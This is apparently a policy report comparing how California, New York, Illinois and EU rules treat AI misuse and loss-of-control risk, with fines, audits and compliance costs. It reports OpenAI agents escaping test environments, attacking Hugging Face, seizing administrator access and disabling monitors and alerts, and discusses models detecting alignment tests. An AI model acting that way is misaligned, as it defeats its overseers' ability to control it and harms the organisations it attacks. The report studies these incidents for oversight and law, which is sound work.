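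According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during its investigation of more than 80 cases in which the company's agents had escaped its control in tests. IBTimes UK points out that this figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta said that OpenAI had not given detailed information on dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned activity, and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which are older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of an incident.

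Several of those involved now want a broader reporting duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Snow told legislators that Cal OES was still evaluating the law's thresholds. Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm, and that agencies be able to adjust the list of reportable incidents as they learn which ones matter. They also suggest longer deadlines for less urgent incidents, and anonymous, combined reports so that companies that look hard for problems aren't penalized for finding them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* lists a hearing on the law's results for 27 October.

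Cal OES must publish an annual summary of incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, lists that due date but showed no filing as of August. The summary will contain only anonymised totals for incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the office keeps to its reading of the law and developers report nothing voluntarily, the break-ins of 2026 may not appear in the first summary.

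## Audits, fines and proof of a breach

California can fine a large developer under SB 53 for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework (penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, 2026). It is usually easier to prove that a developer left out a promised safeguard than that it did a job badly. Published frameworks tend to be more exact about misuse, so enforcement could push developers toward misuse work, although the most prominent state case of 2026 is about loss of control.

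### How large the fines are

| Regime | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
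| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as New York | Attorney general |

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. To reach a similar sum under SB 53, California would have to prove several hundred violations at the maximum penalty. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but SB 53's penalty section has no rule for counting violations. If a company ran a model for 90 days without a promised filter, California might count that as one violation or 90.

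California's legislature had considered much larger fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill that would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $200 million, the first fine could have reached $20 million.

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million cannot be fined under it for failing to report a critical incident. In the EU, even a small company can be fined up to €15 million.

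To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must show that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission can't fine a signatory simply for departing from it. It must show that the company infringed the Act itself, although a departure would be useful evidence. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

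### Missing safeguards and inadequate work

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons classifier on every request to any model above its CBRN threshold, then switches the classifier off for business customers because it slows replies. California would have to show that the framework contained the promise, that the model had passed the threshold, and that the classifier was off. Server settings and emails would probably prove the last point. The state would not need to prove that the classifier would have stopped an attack.

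Suppose a company's framework promises "appropriate alignment training" for agents. Six people spend two months on it, and the agent later hides some of its actions from a customer. The attorney general would have to show what appropriate training would have involved and that this work fell short. The company could call specialists to testify that the field has no settled method. The agent's behaviour wouldn't prove a breach, because even appropriate training can fail.

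These two cases differ in more than the type of risk. The first is about a missing safeguard and the second is about the quality of work, so comparing them directly exaggerates the advantage of misuse cases. Either type of failure can happen with either risk:

| Failure | Risk | What the enforcer must show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised bio classifier switched off | Misuse | The promise applied and the classifier didn't run | Server settings, test requests, staff messages |
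| Bio classifier too weak | Misuse | The classifier fell below a standard of robustness | Attacks by independent testers |
| Promised monitor of internal agents switched off | Loss of control | The promise applied and the monitor didn't run | System logs, staff testimony |
| Alignment training inadequate | Loss of control | What adequate training required, and how the company fell short | Expert opinion, tests that the model may recognise |

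A missing monitor is about as easy to prove as a missing classifier, once someone has access to the company's records. The difference is in proving how well a safeguard works. Testers can attack a classifier and count how often they get through, but a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model detected the test. The Commission would also have to prove negligence, which is hard when competent specialists disagree about what a careful developer would do.

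SB 53 favours developers even more, because inadequate work violates it only if the work fails to meet a standard in the developer's framework.

Outsiders are also more likely to notice a missing safeguard against misuse than one against loss of control. A researcher with an ordinary account can send test questions to a public model and report that nothing blocked them, but only people inside the company can see whether anyone monitors its internal agents. Whistleblowers are therefore especially valuable for exposing missing loss-of-control safeguards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover lawyers' fees. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act does not, according to DLA Piper (2026).

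These differences matter more when the fine is larger. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that an enforcer could prove that a classifier was missing and a 5% chance that it could prove that alignment work was inadequate. At the maximum for a single SB 53 violation, the expected fines are $500,000 and $50,000. The $450,000 gap is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the expected EU fines would be €300 million and €30 million. If easier proof shifts spending toward preventing misuse, it should do so mainly through the EU's fines. The probabilities are invented, and a company would also care about court orders, legal costs and its reputation.

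### False statements and good faith

SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Illinois has a similar ban, and both states make an exception for statements made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

California's exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so it might not protect an honest executive who never checked the facts.

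The exception probably protects developers more for statements about loss of control than for statements about misuse. A company that writes "we believe this model is aligned" can defend itself with favourable test results, even if other specialists distrust the tests. A claim that filters block 99% of dangerous requests would be much harder to defend if the company's own testers had found a rate of 80%. But developers also make factual claims about loss of control. If a company says its staff review every serious alert from its internal agents, and its records show that half went unopened, California could use those records to prove the statement false without having to establish whether the model is aligned.

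A statement can also mislead without being literally false. A company that had never looked for deception could truthfully say, "We have found no evidence of deception." A court would then have to decide whether readers would reasonably assume that the company had looked, and whether it was reasonable to make the statement without looking.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI in February 2026 shows how a case about misalignment safeguards could fail before anyone examined their quality. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need those safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

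The misuse safeguards were much easier to see. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited high-risk cyber uses to a trusted-access programme for vetted security professionals and held back full access for automated use. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI was also deploying the model with its usual safeguards for High biological capability. If OpenAI had dropped one of these safeguards, customers or outside testers could have noticed.

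On misalignment, the dispute was mainly about whether the duty applied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI used proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

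OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed. A prosecutor would have had to argue against OpenAI's reading and, if that failed, prove that the model had an ability the company itself couldn't measure well. Nobody disputed that the model counted as High for cyber risk, because OpenAI had classified it that way.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation shows what a case might look like, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the law.

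The group raised the issue again in July, after OpenAI's models had operated independently for days during the attack on Hugging Face. Johnston told Fortune that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. That was a good question, but the model's autonomy proves little about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

The two articles also describe the *Preparedness Framework* differently. Nolan's February report treats its commitments as binding under California law, while the July report calls the framework voluntary. Both could have been right at the time, because OpenAI published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* between the two reports. A prosecutor would have to establish which document bound the company on the day of the release.

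### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. The state's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of a case under that law.

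Under the older laws, California doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in a particular framework. To prove a fraudulent practice, it also doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest mistake is a weaker defence than under SB 53.

Much of the complaint compares OpenAI's assurances with what it allegedly did. According to the complaint, the company had told the public that it conducted its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that swarms of its agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

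Most of these loss-of-control allegations don't depend on a model's hidden tendencies. If OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, a judge can see a weakness in its monitoring without deciding how to train an honest model. Proving inadequate precautions may therefore be quite practical after a visible failure, but it is much harder beforehand, when the only evidence is a disputed test.

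IBTimes UK reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, one defendant would need 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. OpenAI could easily reach that number if a court counts each person misled as a separate violation, because ChatGPT has a very large number of users in California. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the state's main aim is to force the company to change its practices. A court order to improve monitoring could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine.

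The lawsuit also shows a drawback of relying on what companies disclose. The complaint cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A rival that reads the complaint might look less hard for such behaviour or keep quiet about it. Bonta would answer that OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to.

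Other states have focused on the escapes too. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on 4 August. In it, the states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the attack until the company could show it would run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama opened its own investigation under its deceptive trade practices law. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

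These actions are evidence against the idea that enforcers will pursue only misuse because it is easier to prove. But they followed an attack on a real company and rely mostly on consumer protection law, so they offer little evidence of whether a state would bring a case over poor alignment work that had not yet led to an incident.

Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* describes a programme to strengthen AI expertise in Bonta's office. Discussing the programme in an interview with Reuters, Bonta cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or gave them instructions about suicide. Experience with those cases would help the office deal with misleading claims about safety, but would help less with judging whether a model is deceiving its developer.

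### The AI Office's first steps

The Commission began in August 2026 with information requests about developers' security practices. The Commission uses such requests to gather evidence, and receiving one doesn't imply that a company has broken any rule. But a company that ignores a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to the same 3%. This gives the AI Office a stronger position than Bonta's. If a company answered the Office with a few redacted messages, the Office could treat the answer itself as a breach, whatever risk the questions were about.

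The subject of the requests matters for both risks, because secure storage and isolated test environments hinder both thieves and escaping models. It also suited the Office's staff. The safety unit has over 40 people, and its technical members are reportedly strongest in cybersecurity, so they should be good at finding a badly configured sandbox. They may need outside help to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions or whether a laboratory protocol would help a novice make a pathogen. Their expertise is therefore better suited to cyber questions than to misuse in general.

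The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Direct access would help in testing a classifier suspected of being weak, since the experts could attack it themselves. It would help less in testing alignment, because a model that detects its developer's tests might also detect the Commission's.

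### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for regular outside audits, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. An independent third party must audit the developer's compliance with the Act every year and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that gets 90 days before the duty begins. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that failing to obtain an audit is itself a violation that can lead to a fine.

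The audit checks whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a framework promises that staff will review 5% of the logs from internal agents. If the agents produced 100,000 logs and staff reviewed 4,000, the auditor should report a failure. If staff reviewed 5,000, the company passes, even if a 5% sample was too small to catch a model that rarely misbehaves.

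Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to showing that the processes work as intended. This may help more with loss of control than with misuse, because outside researchers can already test a public chatbot's filters but cannot find out whether a company reviewed its agents' logs. An auditor with access to the company's records could check this, and would also give the attorney general better evidence of a missed procedure.

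Audits are less useful when a developer's promises are vague. An auditor can count log reviews but can hardly check a promise to "take misalignment seriously". A developer that expects an annual audit might remove precise commitments on loss of control to avoid failing it. The developer also hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has some reason to be lenient.

### California's two laws on outside assessors

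On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that could improve the supply of qualified assessors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

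SB 813 could go further than the Illinois audit because it covers assessments of the models themselves. According to a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it takes effect on 1 January and requires verifiers to have appropriate expertise, but the framework is voluntary. A developer that expects a poor result on loss of control can decline to hire a verifier, or perhaps ask one to assess only the misuse safeguards.

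An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes as minimum standards for meeting California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed it. The advanced standards could have been valuable for alignment, because a company can satisfy SB 53 while doing very little in that area. The enacted law lets the agency set the requirements for verifiers, so its effect depends heavily on whether the agency requires expertise in deception and oversight as well as in biology and cybersecurity.

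Similar schemes may follow elsewhere. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal to license verification organisations, which large developers would have to hire for audits. It also describes a Virginia law, SB 384, that orders a study of the idea. A compulsory federal scheme would prevent developers from opting out, but auditors still couldn't fail a company for poor alignment work without a standard to judge it against.

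## What compliance costs for each risk

No developer is known to publish its compliance spending by risk, so a comparison has to combine a few public figures with assumptions. The clearest public figure for a single risk concerns misuse. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. This doesn't show that the law costs developers more for misuse than for loss of control, because Anthropic says it added the filters in response to its own test results, and monitoring AI agents for loss of control may come to cost as much.

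### One-off, per-model and running costs

The table sorts the main compliance costs by whether they arise once, with each new model, or every time a customer uses a model. This sorting is an interpretation, since neither the state laws nor the Code classifies costs.

| Cost | When the developer pays | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Once, then a review at least yearly | Shared |
| Channels for whistleblowers and incident reports | Once, then staff to run them | Shared |
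| Training a weapons classifier | Once, then regular upgrades | Misuse |
| Building simulations that could reveal deception or escape | Once, then replacements as models start to recognise them | Loss of control |
| Tests by staff and outside evaluators | With each model, unless earlier work still applies | Separate for each risk |
| Uplift study | With some models | Misuse |
| Report to the AI Office and public model report | With each model | Shared |
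| Classifiers on customers' requests and answers | With every request | Mostly misuse |
| Monitoring of agents | With every monitored job | Mostly loss of control |
| Security for the weights | Continuously | Shared |
| Independent audit in Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Shared |

The framework is probably one of the cheapest items. If six people spent three months on it at $1 million per person-year, it would cost $1.5 million. Leaving out one of the risks would save little. The public report may cost even less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a developer can include the required information in a system card, and the big companies were already publishing system cards.

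The cost of testing a model depends on how much earlier work the developer can reuse. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and it encourages companies to share test methods and infrastructure. Sharing may save less on tests for loss of control, because a simulation that many companies use is more likely to end up in training data, and a model that has read about it may recognise it.

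Only the running costs grow with the number of customers. A company that doubles its traffic pays the same to test a model but about twice as much to run a classifier on every request. At a large developer, how compliance costs divide between misuse and loss of control therefore depends mostly on which safeguards run all the time.

### Resources under Measure 8.2

Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a signatory to ensure that the people managing systemic risk have resources appropriate to the risks its models pose. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists these resources as people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The measure sets no minimum and doesn't divide the resources between risks.

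No staffing ratio is required, so a signatory with 60 people working on CBRN and three on loss of control hasn't breached one. The AI Office could still ask why three people are enough, and a good answer would depend on what the company sells. Three may be plenty for a chatbot with no access to tools, but would be hard to defend at a company whose agents work unattended for days and whose own tests show that the agents can evade its monitors.

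The Code's recitals support asking that kind of question, because they make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. A company that spent most of its budget on CBRN only because CBRN tests are easier to design would not be following that principle. An appropriate budget can still be small, since Samwald and colleagues accept cheaper methods from a signatory that can demonstrate equal or better results. Low spending on loss of control is therefore not a breach in itself, but a company that can't measure the risk well would struggle to show that its cheap method works.

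Commitment 9 has a separate rule for incident reporting, under which the resources required depend on how severe the incident was and how far the model was involved. The rule is the same whether a criminal or an AI agent carried out the attack. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance but sets no staffing or budget requirements for either risk.

### What Anthropic's 5% measures

The 5% figure comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January 2026. He wrote that the classifiers that detect and block bioweapon-related outputs are, in some models, "close to 5% of total inference costs". Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

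The figure applies only to some models, so the share across the whole company is probably lower. If those models made up half of Anthropic's inference costs and the rest ran without such classifiers, the overall share would be 2.5%. The figure also covers only the cost of serving the models, not the cost of the researchers who build and upgrade the classifiers. It is limited to biology, so any filters against cyberattacks would add to the cost. Amodei didn't explain how Anthropic calculated it.

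The share may also fall. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would keep working on more efficient classifiers, and that it might make sense for companies to share such advances with one another. A classifier that cost half as much to run would narrow the cost gap between the two risks, even if no one did more about loss of control.

None of the four laws mentions classifiers, but Amodei's claim that there is "nothing requiring companies to keep their classifiers" is too strong. Many signatories would struggle to meet the Code's robustness standard without a classifier, and in California a developer that promises one is bound by that promise until it amends its framework.

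### What OpenAI's 16% measures

OpenAI's figure is larger but covers much more. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This reasoning is done by Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and works out whether content breaks it.

OpenAI checks text about biology or self-harm in two stages. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner then examines it against a detailed list of categories. For image generation and for the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones as they appear. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product.

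The 16% is therefore a maximum during a launch, and it covers many harms unrelated to CBRN or loss of control. OpenAI didn't publish the share for biology alone or define "total compute", which probably means the computing power used to serve the new product. The figure doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much as Anthropic on preventing bioweapons misuse.

An example with invented numbers shows why checking requests can cost much more during a launch than in normal service. Suppose running a small classifier on a request costs 0.5% as much as answering it, and running a reasoning model costs 40% as much. If the classifier sends one request in 20 to the reasoning model, the two together add 2.5% to the cost of answering. If the company is more cautious during a launch and sends one request in four, they add 10.5%.

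OpenAI has also released a free, downloadable version of the tool. It applies whatever policy a developer writes, so a company could in principle give it a policy about agents that exceed their permissions, though OpenAI doesn't describe that use. It saves a smaller developer the cost of building such a tool, but not the cost of running it. OpenAI warns that it can be slow and need a lot of computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can perform better.

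### Official estimates

California's legislative analyses estimate what SB 53 costs the state but not what it costs developers, and they don't separate misuse from loss of control.

In August 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and some outside consultants. At that point, the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and required yearly audits of large developers from 2030. The September amendments moved the reports to Cal OES and removed the audits, a cost that Illinois will now impose on many of the same companies.

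An analysis of the amended bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the full Assembly, gave new figures:

- Cal OES: possibly in the low millions of dollars a year, plus one-time costs to set up incident reporting.
- Department of Technology: possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, for its recommendations on the law's definitions.
- Department of Justice: at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, if it hires staff for enforcement.

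Another $2.5 million was for planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, which has little to do with compliance.

The same analysis contains indirect evidence about developers' costs. Anthropic wrote in support that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, the extra cost to those companies was small, though Anthropic, as a supporter, had a reason to make compliance sound easy. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the quarterly summaries of internal use and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. The analysis quotes only parts of their letter, and those parts include no estimate of what compliance would cost, which is weak evidence that the cost is modest.

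In the EU, the Code's recitals state that work on systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", but they give no amount. The closest public figure comes from the AI Office's tender for outside help, which provisionally allots €1.8 million each to CBRN and loss of control. That money pays for help to a regulator, so it is a poor guide to what a developer would spend. The Office's own costs may also rise. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's lead drafters called for the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

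### A worked comparison

The example below compares bioweapons misuse with loss of control at one large, imaginary developer. Apart from the 5%, which is Amodei's figure, every number is an assumption:

- The developer's total inference costs are $10 billion a year, and a bioweapons classifier accounts for 5% of them.
- It releases four models a year that need a full assessment.
- For each model and each risk, 15 people spend 20 business days on testing, at $1 million per person-year and 250 working days a year.
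- Once a year it runs an uplift trial with 150 volunteers, at $5,000 each for pay and materials, and ten laboratory staff who work for six months at $300,000 a year.

The classifier costs $500 million a year. Testing one model for one risk costs $1.2 million, excluding compute, so testing four models costs $4.8 million for bioweapons and another $4.8 million for loss of control. The uplift trial adds about $2.3 million to the cost for misuse.

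On these assumptions, about 99% of the spending that addresses only one of the two risks goes toward misuse, and almost all of that pays for the classifier. The testing figures hardly affect this result. If compute made every test ten times as expensive, testing for loss of control would cost $48 million, still less than a tenth of the classifier's cost.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a cost of the law:

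| Assumption | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| All of the spending counts as compliance | $507 million | $5 million |
| The classifier would have run without the law | $7 million | $5 million |
| Without the law, there is a one-in-five chance that the company would have dropped the classifier | $107 million | $5 million |
| All spending counts, and agent monitoring also takes 5% of inference costs | $507 million | $505 million |
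| The same, but agents account for only 40% of inference and the company monitors nothing else | $507 million | $205 million |

Some of the tests would also have happened without the law, which would lower both columns.

The table leaves out security because it serves both risks. If a company spent $300 million a year on security, counting it all as protection against thieves would add the full amount to the misuse column, while splitting it equally would add $150 million to each column. The choice could change the reported totals a great deal, but the company would need the same locks and encryption either way.

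### Whether the classifier would have run anyway

Amodei wrote that Anthropic introduced its bioweapons classifiers in mid-2025, when its tests showed its models were getting close to a dangerous level. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections under its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*. SB 53 was not yet law then, and the Commission's enforcement powers were about a year away, so no regulator could have fined the company for leaving the classifiers out. The law was probably not Anthropic's main reason for adding them, though the company may have had the coming EU rules in mind.

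Later years are harder to predict. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers and all of them end up less safe. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 similarly argued that, without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If they are right, more of the $500 million becomes a cost of the law as competition increases, even if the company's spending never changes. The one-in-five chance in the table is a guess at where a company might be after a few years of this competition.

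This reasoning applies mainly to companies that already run classifiers. Amodei wrote that some other developers have them too, but not all. For a developer that must add classifiers to comply, the law causes the whole cost.

### What monitoring agents might cost

Monitoring agents for misalignment, as OpenAI does with Astra, is hard to do cheaply. A weapons classifier can quickly skip most requests because few of them involve pathogens. A misalignment monitor can skip less, because an agent could do something harmful in the middle of an ordinary coding job. A monitor that reads everything the agent writes, at a twentieth of the agent's cost per word, adds 5% to the cost of the job. A larger monitor that was harder to deceive would cost more.

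Someone also has to respond to the alerts. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. Keeping five on duty would take 25 people and cost $25 million a year at the rate in the example, about five times the cost of testing four models for loss of control.

The cost of monitoring should grow as customers move from chatbots to agents, and within a few years it could well reach the same scale as the cost of the bioweapons classifier. But companies have more freedom to keep the monitoring cost low, because customers are unlikely to notice if a company monitors only one agent job in ten. The monitoring would also catch some misuse, such as a criminal using an agent to break into a network.

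### Delay and staff time

A delay can cost more than all the tests. A company that spends $5 billion a year on computers for training would waste about $190 million by leaving them idle for two weeks. OpenAI probably lost less from its two-week training pause than this calculation suggests, since it could presumably use many of the computers for other work. Concern about loss of control played a large part in both that pause and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is doubtful that either was a cost of complying with the law, because OpenAI also had a voluntary policy to follow and commercial reasons.

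Dollar totals also don't show which resources are scarce. Classifiers mostly use chips, while work on deception and oversight mostly uses experienced researchers, and a company can't quickly swap one for the other. Amodei wrote that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, which suggests that the company pays for them out of customer revenue rather than its research budget. If other companies do the same, the largest misuse cost may take very little from work on loss of control.

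Staff time for testing costs far less, but it could take more away from other safety work. The Code specifies four risks, three of them mainly about misuse. To cover all four, the developer in the example would need 16 rounds of testing a year, which would take about 19 person-years and cost $19 million. Those 19 person-years would be almost a third of the time available in a safety department of 60 people.

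## Whether the rules have changed how developers divide their effort

The clearest change that a developer has tied to these laws came in May 2026, when OpenAI published a set of loss-of-control tiers to meet SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic also moved a great deal of staff time and computing power toward loss of control in 2026, but neither company cited a law as a reason. They mainly cited break-ins by their own agents.

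### What would show an effect

A convincing case that a law changed a developer's work would need evidence that the change came after the legal duty, that the developer gave the duty as its reason, and that companies not covered by the law did not make the same change at about the same time.

The timing of a change is weaker evidence that the rules caused it than it seems, because companies read drafts and prepare early. The reasons companies give can also mislead. A company that wants credit for caution will call a change voluntary. A company that stopped training because it judged the risk unacceptable under the Code might not want to say so publicly, since people would ask why it had started.

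Comparing companies is even harder, because the laws cover nearly every company worth comparing. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, but the AI Act still binds it, and SB 53 very likely does too. Comparing states doesn't help either, because New York amended its law to match California's within months. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Small developers are exempt from the heavier duties, but they are a poor comparison group because they tend to have weaker models and would probably do less of this work with or without a law.

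A law that imposes equal duties for both risks can also raise the share of effort a company spends on whichever risk it had neglected. Suppose a company has 40 people working on misuse and ten on loss of control, and a law leads it to hire ten more for each. Loss of control's share of the staff rises from 20% to about 29%.

### The sequence from 2023 to 2026

The table sets the main changes in developers' practice beside the main legal dates.

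| Date | Change or legal step | Main risk | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first frameworks | Both | Own policy |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | Both | Voluntary commitment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its framework and gives more attention to misalignment during internal use | Both | Own policy |
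| May to August 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI announce safeguards against biological misuse | Misuse | Models might have dangerous abilities |
| July and August 2025 | Final Code; EU duties begin | Both | Legal step |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Both | Legal step |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework | Both | SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Both | Legal step |
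| February 2026 | Anthropic stops committing to the costliest safeguards on its own | Both | Competition; bad incentives in the old policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments and moves staff to security | Mostly loss of control | Flawed environments; growing exposure to attack |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a governance framework with loss-of-control tiers | Both | SB 53 and the Code |
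| August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Both | Legal step |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose training pauses | Loss of control | Incidents; at OpenAI, also Astra's cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Loss of control | An escape in training; its own safety standards |

Developers had frameworks well before any law required them. OpenAI (2023) set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its framework, and Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* lists similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's legislature acknowledged this in Section 1(l) of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, so it expected the law to have some effect.

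Developers also began emphasizing misuse before the laws were enforced. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how, within about three months, four companies stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities and started claiming that safeguards made those models safe. Anthropic made the change in May, OpenAI in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August. The EU duties also began in August, so the Act may have influenced the last two, but a simpler explanation is that all four had built models of similar ability at about the same time.

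Stein-Perlman found much less on misalignment than on misuse. Anthropic promised to write an argument for safety once its models could do a junior researcher's job. xAI planned to measure how often its models lied or flattered users, then train or prompt them to be more honest. He thought xAI's plan would miss a model that schemed subtly. The gap in how developers treated the two risks was already wide in the summer of 2025, before anyone had enforced the rules.

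### Where developers cite the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to passing the causal test. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and the document's wording supports this claim. The definition of loss of control starts with the Code's wording and adds SB 53's language on evasion and on autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. OpenAI also applies some processes to internal models because of the risk of "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that appears in SB 53.

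A year earlier, OpenAI had treated sandbagging and self-replication only as research categories, which The Decoder described as areas with limited understanding or inadequate test methods. OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved those problems since. The most likely reason it wrote loss-of-control tiers anyway is that the Code requires them. But the Code also requires tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI has published none.

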